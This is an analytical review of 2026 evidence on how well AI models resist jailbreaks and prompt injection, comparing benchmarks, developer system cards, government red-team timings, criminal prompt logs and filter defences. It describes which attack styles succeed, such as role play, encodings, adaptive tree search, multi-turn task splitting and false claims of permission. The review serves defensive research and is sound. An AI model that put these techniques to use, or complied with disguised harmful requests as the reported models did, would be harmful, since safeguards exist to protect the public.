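*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, does separate attacks by type. The researchers sent eight open models 264 requests covering eleven kinds of harm, from weapons to defamation, first in plain text and then altered by known jailbreaks. Each attack used a single message and did not adjust to the model's replies. The results below cover eleven attacks because the researchers dropped a twelfth that their judge could not handle.

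| Form of the request | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 11.1% |
| All attacks together | 18.7% |
| Role play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and structured formats | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text | 12.0% to 14.9%, depending on the type |

Encodings and altered text did little better than asking plainly, while giving the model a story or a form to fill in worked much better. Gemma 4 had shown the opposite pattern in aiXamine. Maple and colleagues point out that a low success rate for encodings may mean some models could not decode the text.

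On a set of replies that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have wrongly flagged safe replies less often in the benchmark itself, because otherwise even a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%, and every rate in the table is lower. Many of the benchmark's replies may have been plain refusals, which are easier to judge. Still, a difference of one to four points between encoded and plain requests is too small to rely on, while the gap of about 25 points for role play is more convincing.

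The benchmark also appears to show that larger models resist attacks better. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by an average of about 21 points in the three smaller models. The average across all the models was 7.6 points, so the average change in the five larger ones must have been about zero. Three of those five, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than in plain text.

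But the small models also came from different developers and included the older Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers had used to choose the attack settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's good result here shows that, on average, it resisted this set of attacks no worse than it resisted plain requests. It doesn't show that the model is hard to jailbreak, and FAR.AI broke it almost every time.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

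FAR.AI tested only static attacks, including follow-up messages written in advance. It left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that those methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

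Fable 5's history also shows why a test that finds nothing does not prove a model is secure. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic addressed the problem. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, so its result describes Fable 5 after that change.

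### Attacks that adapt to Claude

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* fills part of the gap by comparing static and adaptive attacks on the same models. The study began with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later round added Fable 5.1. In each attack, an uncensored open model wrote the prompts without a human expert's help. In the persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without access to the target's reply. In repeated rewriting, it read each refusal and rewrote the prompt. In tree search, it wrote several versions at a time, dropped the weak ones and developed the rest.

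| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion, one try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

(The tests of repeated rewriting covered only about half of the 7,826 requests.)

Tree search succeeded more often than fixed disguises partly because each disguise got one try at a request, while a tree search could send many messages and still count as one attempt. Extra tries cannot explain the whole gap, because most successful adaptive attacks worked within the first one or two rounds of revision. The persuasion attack had no second round, yet it worked on Fable 5.1 almost as often as tree search did.

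These results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. A model can answer 5% of harmful requests, each after a different rewording, without any single jailbreak working on 75% of a domain. The two studies also cover different harms. Franco's requests range from misinformation and copyright infringement to malware, and Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, which FAR.AI did not test. Franco's rate is more relevant for someone who needs one particular answer, while FAR.AI's finding is more relevant for someone who wants reliable help throughout a weapons project.

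Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. Franco pooled the results of tree search and persuasion, the two attacks run on all three models, and found success rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. If this is right, Anthropic's gains from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 did not carry over to the next release. However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and a more persuasive attacker could have caused some of the rise.

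Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 also depends on how often each model replied. Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56%. Among the prompts that the models answered, tree search succeeded about equally often, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5, while persuasion succeeded on 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.7% for Fable 5. Fable 5 seems to be better at recognising a harmful request in persuasive wording, but no better at resisting tree search once it has started to engage.

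### Conversations instead of single messages

An attacker can also spread a request over several turns. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested this on 15 commercial models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. In a separate test of 1,456 conversations in total, the attacker could reframe a refused request, break a task into parts or escalate gradually.

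Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversation. The three models below were all more vulnerable in conversation.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

All three of Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted better in conversation than against single prompts, and the rate for Nova Lite fell by almost 35 points. This may be partly because the two tests used different requests. There were only about 97 conversations per model, far too few to cover all 2,006 prompts, so some of the change in either direction may come from the subject matter. The single prompts that worked best were often about fairly mild harms, such as profanity and specialised advice.

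Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest effect of any single setting, lowering the attack success rate in conversation by 44.83 points. OpenAI found a much smaller effect when it gave o1-preview more time to think against human attackers, but o1-preview always did some reasoning, while Conley and Chang compared reasoning with none. A report that Grok 4.1 Fast was vulnerable would mean little without stating whether the tester had reasoning turned on.

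Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a company might add to a finished product. Their results therefore show the weaknesses that such protections would have to address, but do not predict how often an attack would succeed on a protected product. Cisco has a commercial interest in these weaknesses because it sells products to address them.

### The newest models

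FAR.AI's report predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that includes its own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also measures whether models still answer harmless requests, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

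The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools, already has figures for some models released in November. Gray Swan tests models with single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that one attempt will succeed.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

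Google's model was again easier to break than OpenAI's, but the gap looks much smaller than the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's test. An average over many attacks can hide a few that work nearly every time, so the smaller gap does not show that Google has caught up. All three models were slightly easier to break on biology than on chemistry, whereas in FAR.AI's test biology was the best-defended domain for Grok and Gemini. The two tests used different requests, attacks and scoring, so neither ranking of the two domains should be taken as general.

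Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to models whose names they did not know, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the contestants never broke a model.

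## Reports from developers, government testers and attack logs

Outside red teams usually attack the public version of a model. Developers can also switch off the filters and test the model alone, or rerun a test on older versions. Government experts help some developers find attacks and fix the weaknesses they exploit, and criminals sometimes leave records of what they typed. Academics rarely see any of this evidence, and it becomes public only when a developer chooses to release it or an attacker is careless.

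### OpenAI's scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's cards often give older models' scores on the same test, which makes it easier to compare versions. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tested versions back to GPT-5.1. The image tests combined text and a picture into a request the model should refuse. The prompt-injection tests hid instructions in material the model read during a task, such as search results, to see whether it would follow them against the user's wishes. The table shows the share of safe replies or resisted attacks.

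| Test | GPT-5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: hate | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Images: extremism | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Images: self-harm | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Images: erotic content | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Prompt injection: connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
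| Prompt injection: search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | Not given | 91.0% |

The image scores were already high for GPT-5.1 and have changed little since. OpenAI describes the small declines as statistically insignificant. These tests measure whether a model refuses a harmful request that includes a picture, not whether it can handle a rotated photograph or a misleading label.

Resistance to prompt injection improved much more. In the search and function-call test, failures fell from about 58% for GPT-5.1 to 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size does not explain the scores within the GPT-5.6 family. The smaller Terra resisted 94.6% of these attacks, more than Sol, and Luna resisted 89.7%.

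However, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, says that the two prompt-injection tests came from the same data as the model's training. It also warns that such tests overstate robustness because the company can test only known attacks. A near-perfect score therefore mainly shows that OpenAI has fixed the known weaknesses.

The GPT-5.2 card also includes a test of known jailbreaks, which addresses more directly whether old tricks still work. OpenAI inserted these jailbreaks into harmful requests and left out examples that all its models, including GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. The Thinking version, which reasons before answering, improved from 95.9% safe replies in GPT-5.1 to 97.5% in GPT-5.2. The faster Instant version rose from 85.0% in an October 2025 release of GPT-5 to 97.6% in GPT-5.1, then fell to 87.8% in GPT-5.2.

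Known jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often on GPT-5.2 Instant as on the version before it. OpenAI blamed some of the failures on its automatic grader and the rest on a real regression in handling requests for help with illegal activity. Most of the protection gained in one release was apparently lost in the next, even though OpenAI was actively working on safety.

### Rescored models and retired tests

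Two cards can report different scores for the same model on a test with the same name. GPT-5.1 Thinking gave safe replies to 93.6% of the image requests about self-harm according to the GPT-5.2 card, and 98.4% according to the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI had found that the grader marked some safe replies as unsafe and planned to correct this, which may explain the change. The company also warns that its comparisons use the latest versions of older models.

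The difference can distort a trend built from several cards. Within the GPT-5.6 card, failures fell only from 1.6% to 1.1%. Comparing the old 93.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.9% would instead suggest a fall from 6.4% to 1.1%.

OpenAI also replaces tests that have become too easy. In the GPT-5 card, it said it would soon stop publishing results from an older set of harmful requests because the scores no longer showed small changes. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI's jailbreak test used attackers that adapted over several turns. OpenAI reported that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, but called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

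OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then retired both prompt-injection tests in the table as saturated, although GPT-5.6 Sol had still failed 9% of the search and function-call attacks. Harder tests measure progress among new models better, but once a developer stops publishing results from an old test, outsiders may not notice if the weakness returns. OpenAI says it also checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which should catch some returning weaknesses.

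### How much GPT-6 Astra improved

For Astra, OpenAI assembled a new fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other AI models to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models therefore did badly on them, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This tests whether Astra's training protects it against a different attacker, but it doesn't remove the bias, because that attacker's prompts were also written to defeat the older models.

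The same bias may affect OpenAI's figures for cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, and it credits new training techniques for the difference. Some of that difference could come from testing Sol on prompts written to beat it or its predecessors.

Adaptive attacks provide better evidence. OpenAI tested Astra with multi-turn attackers that it had kept out of training and that differed considerably from those used in training. It scored the model by its worst result, so if an attacker had ten attempts, for example, Astra passed only if it resisted all ten. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, so its new protection seems to extend beyond the attacks it was trained on.

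Prompt injection also became less effective. In results OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card in the summer, the model rarely failed against instructions typed directly into the chat but failed more often when they arrived through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI reports that resistance to attacks through outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

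Gray Swan's test gives a less flattering picture of the same model. It used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's public contests, and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If all scenarios were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra's chance of failing on each attempt would be

1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%

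The equivalent figure for Sol is about 2.1%. If some scenarios are harder than others, the true averages are higher. Much of the gap between OpenAI's 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5% comes from counting one attempt for the first figure and 15 for the second, though the attacks also differed. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so refusal training may not be the only reason for its improvement.

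### A missing refusal in GPT-6.2 Astra

The next major release partly reversed this progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports regressions in jailbreak resistance in both new models. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse, and Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

SecureBio, an outside tester, gave an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra a set of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused them when OpenAI switched off the surrounding classifiers, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra still did. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused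 every request in the set. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

This is unusually direct evidence on whether robustness carries over from one model to the next. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was still highly capable in biology but had lost a refusal that its predecessor had. OpenAI restored the refusal quickly once it knew about the gap, which suggests that each release needs fresh testing even when the repair is quick. The evidence covers a single benchmark, and the early version may have been missing a training stage that OpenAI always intended to add.

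Testing the finished product would not have revealed the gap, because every version with full production safeguards refused the requests throughout. A second layer of protection can therefore hide a regression in the first. The second layer protects the public at launch, but the system then depends on that layer alone without outsiders knowing.

### Anthropic's mixed results

Anthropic's cards also show uneven progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but part of the evidence comes from a new benchmark, so the result is not a direct continuation of earlier measurements. In Anthropic's coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones.

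The card for Claude Mythos 5, whose results Anthropic also applies to Fable 5, reports the best score yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But Mythos 5 did not clearly improve on earlier models in tests of safety in coding and computer use, where it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Some of Fable 5's protection comes from Anthropic setting its classifiers to block more borderline requests than they did for earlier models.

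A search up to early December 2026 found no series of repeated tests from Anthropic that extends to Claude Fable 5.2, and none from Google that extends to Gemini 4. Most of the evidence here therefore comes from OpenAI's releases, and the trend may differ for other developers' models.

### How long government experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute's team looks for universal jailbreaks and records how long it takes to find one. By late 2025 it had spent about two years doing this with most of the leading developers. It reported attacks to OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and to Anthropic on its classifiers, and helped both companies fix the weaknesses.

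Davies concluded from this work that some safeguards have improved considerably, but all remain vulnerable. His team had found a jailbreak for every model it tried. He attributed the improvement more to developers' effort and investment than to greater model capability. He also concluded that robustness varies widely between domains, providers and forms of access. He gave approximate times for three comparisons.

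| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | More than 42 |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Latest models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Anyone who can download a model's weights (its internal numbers) can change them and remove the refusals. This limits what any repair can achieve once a developer has released the weights, even if the repaired model resists every old trick before someone alters it. Davies saw much less progress on protecting models with downloadable weights.

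The institute's times are for experts, and Davies calls them a rough measure. An amateur might take much longer, or might finish in minutes by copying a prompt an expert has published.

### Whether the times support the effort explanation

The comparison within one model is the strongest evidence for the second claim, because a difference in capability cannot explain why biological requests took 30 times as long. Davies attributes the extra time to companies' dedicated work on biological misuse, and FAR.AI's leaderboard shows similarly uneven protection. But biology may also be harder for an attacker because a useful answer about a complicated laboratory procedure has to be accurate at many steps, which is more difficult to get from a model than hateful text.

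The comparison across six months is weaker evidence of improvement than its ratio suggests. The team used a public attack it already knew against the first model. If the second model's developer had blocked only that attack, and inventing a new one would have taken seven hours on either model, the recorded time would still have risen from ten minutes to seven hours, even though both models were equally hard to break with a new attack.

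But seven hours could also understate how much the defences had improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so it may have been more skilled by the time it tested the second model. Testing both models with the same attackers and the same starting knowledge would separate these effects, though the attackers would have to avoid using what they learned on one model against the other.

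Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31), which Davies cites as evidence that it is not the main cause. The data come from a competition with Gray Swan, and the measure of capability was each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If the models in the contest were all fairly capable, the correlation would be weaker than across a wider range of capability.

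The other nine-tenths of the variation includes differences in model design, the choice of attacks and chance, as well as anything the developers did on purpose, so it doesn't measure effort. None of the comparisons include the hours or money a company spent on defence. Davies's team has worked closely with developers and may have good reason to credit their investment, but outsiders can't check this from the times alone.

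OpenAI's reports supply some of the missing evidence. GPT-6 Astra became more robust after a known change in training, and GPT-6.2 Astra regained a refusal it had lost after OpenAI intervened. These cases support the view that robustness depends on targeted work. They also show that work on one release does not automatically protect the next.

### What attackers type

Laboratory tests cannot show which tricks criminals rely on. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The records came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The hackers ranged from novices to skilled operators and mostly used closed commercial models.

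Few of these attackers seem to have needed to disguise their requests in unusual ways. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding, and wrote that "most of the time" the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied, as quoted in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. Some said they owned the system they wanted to attack, or were taking part in a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to find flaws in its software. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* concludes that such claims are often sufficient and that attackers no longer need elaborate jailbreaks.

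Other attackers split a malicious project into small pieces across several sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Talos found that the models' guardrails "did not provide much protection" and achieved little even when they reacted. This was true across models and platforms.

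A false claim of permission is as easy to make as a misspelling, but it exploits a different weakness. The model can read the request but may not be able to tell whether it is legitimate, because security professionals ask for the same kind of help every day. Improving the model's ability to decode ciphers, or training it to refuse harmful encoded requests, would not help it determine who owns a server, so this attack could still work after a developer had fixed every Base64 trick.

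Encodings may be absent from the logs even if they still work, because people who get what they want by claiming permission have no reason to try a cipher. The sample also leaves out attackers careful enough to hide their records. It comes from coding assistants, so it provides little evidence about requests concerning weapons or about pictures sent to a chatbot. Someone blocked by strong biological safeguards might go to more trouble than someone asking for help with a software flaw.

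Companies that look for jailbreaks get attention for unusual tricks, while criminals only need working code. The security startup SPLX stands to gain business from weaknesses in AI models. A day after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, it reported that a spelling-based disguise worked on the model, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5*. SPLX's report and the findings on criminals can therefore both be accurate, even though the latter contain hardly any disguises.

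Developers can also check public claims against their own usage records. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. It said the others contained only general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

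Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its objection is reasonable, since a reply can break a refusal rule without giving an attacker anything useful. The usage review is harder to assess because reviewers can count only the misuse they recognise, and a request disguised or split up well enough to fool the safeguards might also look innocent to them.

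## Trials of patches and safety classifiers

A developer that learns of a working jailbreak can block that one prompt, train a model or filter on similar prompts, or add a check that works no matter how the user disguises the request. These repairs differ in how many variants they stop, how many harmless requests they block and how much of the work carries over to the next model. They address jailbreaks and inputs that filters miss, so none of them would stop a model from mistaking an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod.

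### Learning from one example

The narrowest patch is a list of forbidden prompts. It takes almost no compute and blocks hardly any harmless requests, but an attacker may get past it by changing a word. A developer can widen it a little by matching patterns of text instead of exact prompts.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence can block a family of jailbreaks when the defender has seen very few examples of it. The study used six families against three models, each behind Meta's Llama Guard 2, a filter that checks requests. The defender saw as few as one successful example from each family. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of that example, aimed at other harmful requests, so that the defence could learn to recognise the whole family rather than one prompt. The final test used new prompts of the same kind and variants the defender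 had never seen. In the cipher family, for instance, the examples used a letter-shifting cipher or numeric character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

Given one example from each attack family, pattern matching cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it did much worse on unseen variants. Retraining the filter worked better, cutting the success rate by 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for unseen ones. Much of the improvement came from adding imitations of the examples to the training data. Across familiar and unseen attacks together, about 12% succeeded when the filter was trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when it was also trained on 1,000 imitations per family.

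Training the main model on attacks seems to generalize less well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments at Anthropic, training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in other settings, such as when the attack moved from ordinary text to computer code.

Repairs of this kind also can't start until somebody notices the attack. Peng and colleagues accept this delay where each failure does little harm, but warn against relying on quick repairs where a single answer could cause a disaster.

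### What a filter learns from encoded examples

Encodings are harder for filters to learn than role play. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests. The filter caught 72% of them in plain English, 50% inside a role-play template, 20% inside program code and 12% in Base64.

The researchers then built a much smaller filter and updated it with up to about 50 examples of each of ten attacks. It typically needed two examples to reach its best detection rate on an attack. It took longer to learn Base64 and Zulu, and its detection rate for them often levelled off lower. In a run that trained one filter on all ten attacks in turn, the filter caught every test prompt when it used all the examples. When training on each attack stopped early, it caught 86% of the Base64 prompts and 92% of the Zulu ones. Its performance on ordinary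 English prompts barely changed as it learned each attack.

These results may overstate how well the filter works. The filter is a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters, which probably cannot decode Base64. It may have learned to treat all Base64 text as harmful. All the encoded examples were harmful and all the harmless test prompts were in plain English, so a filter that blocked every message in Base64 or Zulu would have scored just as well. Peng and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on ordinary user chats, so their test also doesn't show how often harmless requests in Base64 or Zulu would be refused.

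Repairs made by training on examples also need constant updating. *DARWIN* (2026) criticises existing filters for staying fixed after release, and instead keeps retraining a filter against an attacking system that also changes. The resulting filter catches an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks.

### Harmful requests or odd lettering

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran the missing control for pictures of text. The team built a detector that screens a picture and its accompanying text before they reach a vision-language model. They trained it without real jailbreaks, using 239 harmless picture-text pairs and copies altered with mismatched text, inserted harmful phrases or role-play instructions.

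Two sets of 250 pictures tested whether detectors react to harm or to lettering. One set showed harmful requests in varied fonts, sizes and colours, some partly covered. The other showed harmless questions with the same styling and distortions. The table shows how often a detector would rate a randomly chosen harmful input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50%.

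| Detector | Harmless inputs are ordinary picture questions | Harmless inputs are pictures of text |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect-7B | 81% | 17% |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 97% | 59% |
| JailDAM | 83% | 54% |
| SelfGuard | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The three older detectors apparently relied heavily on whether the input contained a picture of text. Two of them did little better than guessing at telling harmful pictures from matched harmless ones, and HiddenDetect-7B usually rated the harmless ones as more suspicious. A benchmark without the matched harmless pictures would have made HiddenDetect-13B look almost as good as SelfGuard.

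SelfGuard's own score is suspiciously high, though. The harmless questions came from XSTest, a collection for testing whether models refuse too much. In a separate test, SelfGuard wrongly flagged 18% of harmless inputs that contained dangerous-sounding words, compared with 7% of harmless role play and 4% of harmless pictures with loosely related text. A detector prone to this error should have scored lower on XSTest. Every harmless picture also came with the same typed instruction, to answer the question in the image. If the harmful pictures came with a different instruction, the detector could have told the two groups apart from the instruction alone.

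The detector is fast, taking 0.058 seconds per input on a single graphics card. Its main drawback is wrong refusals, which depend on how suspicious an input must be before the detector flags it. At the most cautious setting tested, it caught every attack, but a quarter of the inputs it flagged were harmless. The most permissive setting cut that share to about 1% but missed 31% of attacks. Jing and colleagues leave the study of attacks that adapt to the detector for later work.

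### Decoding before checking

A filter could also decode the input and check the resulting text. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that handle common encodings such as Base64 and ROT13, as well as structured data and text extracted from images. This should take little computing time and stop harmful requests written in simple ciphers or shown as legible text in images. Because the filter checks the decoded text, it wouldn't block a pancake recipe just for being in Morse code.

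Decoding also works well against combined transformations. In the earlier example, where 20 simple transformations produced 400 forms, a filter with 20 decoders could undo all 400 if it applied the decoders one after another and detected when it had reached plain text.

Decoding fails when the filter has no decoder for the code, as when a user invents one and explains it in the prompt. A capable model may still follow the explanation. With pictures, the filter similarly has to read at least as well as the model it protects. If the model can read small or blurred print that the filter's text reader cannot, the request gets through. Timm and colleagues did not test decoding by itself, and they warn against relying on text filters alone.

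The equivalent for photographs would be to turn each picture upright before the model processes it. But *RotBench* found that leading models have trouble recognising quarter turns, so this step could introduce errors.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025, start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block, rather than from known attacks. The list for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry and blocks purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each item. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these, apply known jailbreaks to them, and combine several of these changes. They use the results, along with a large pool of harmless text, to train one classifier to check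 the user's input and another to check the model's reply as it appears.

The output classifier matters most against perturbations that take little effort, such as putting a request in Morse code or in a rotated picture of text. It can block the harmful reply without decoding the request, so an attacker must disguise the reply as well.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. To earn up to $15,000, they had to use a single jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They tried encodings and text in images, among many other methods. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.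 The main strategies in the best reports exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers.

One reported attack seemed to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Even a perfect classifier can fail to protect users if the software around it is slow to stop a flagged reply.

The prototype was also unusable, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. An improved version, trained to block only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests with jailbreaks and transformations absent from its training, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. Human attackers did not test this version. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about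 1.74%, so covering more weapons seems to have increased wrong refusals.

In these experiments, larger classifiers trained to recognise disguised harm caught more attacks than smaller ones trained on the same data. More training data also helped, and a greater variety of transformations generally did too. Size helped the chat models in the earlier experiments less consistently, perhaps because their training had so many other aims.

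### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. But suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that a classifier catches 95% of these. Among a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are not. The classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of these that the classifier catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

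P(harmful, given a refusal) = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

The table applies this to the same invented traffic. The lower two rates match the refusal figures for Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 systems.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

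This effect doesn't show up in benchmarks that contain as many harmful inputs as harmless ones. Almost every input that SelfGuard flagged at its most permissive setting in testing was harmful, but on traffic like this, most of its flags at that setting would be false alarms.

A second classifier can reduce wrongful rejections of harmless requests. If a quick classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and a more careful one wrongly rejects 1% of those, together they reject 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of harmless requests. The careful classifier has to examine only about one request in 20. However, a harmful request gets through if either classifier misses it.

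Some users get far more false alarms than average. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so chemistry students are affected more than people asking for travel tips.

### A cheaper check inside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute the system needs. When Anthropic calibrated the 2025 design to refuse few real requests, testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each. That design judged a request and its reply separately, and some replies look harmless without the request. Anthropic therefore replaced it with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both.

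They then added a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while writing. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. During training it averages over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word does not cause a whole reply to be flagged. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe needs almost no extra computation. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

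In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the system refuses. Anthropic reports that this adds about 1% more computation. The table compares the designs, counting an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

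| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

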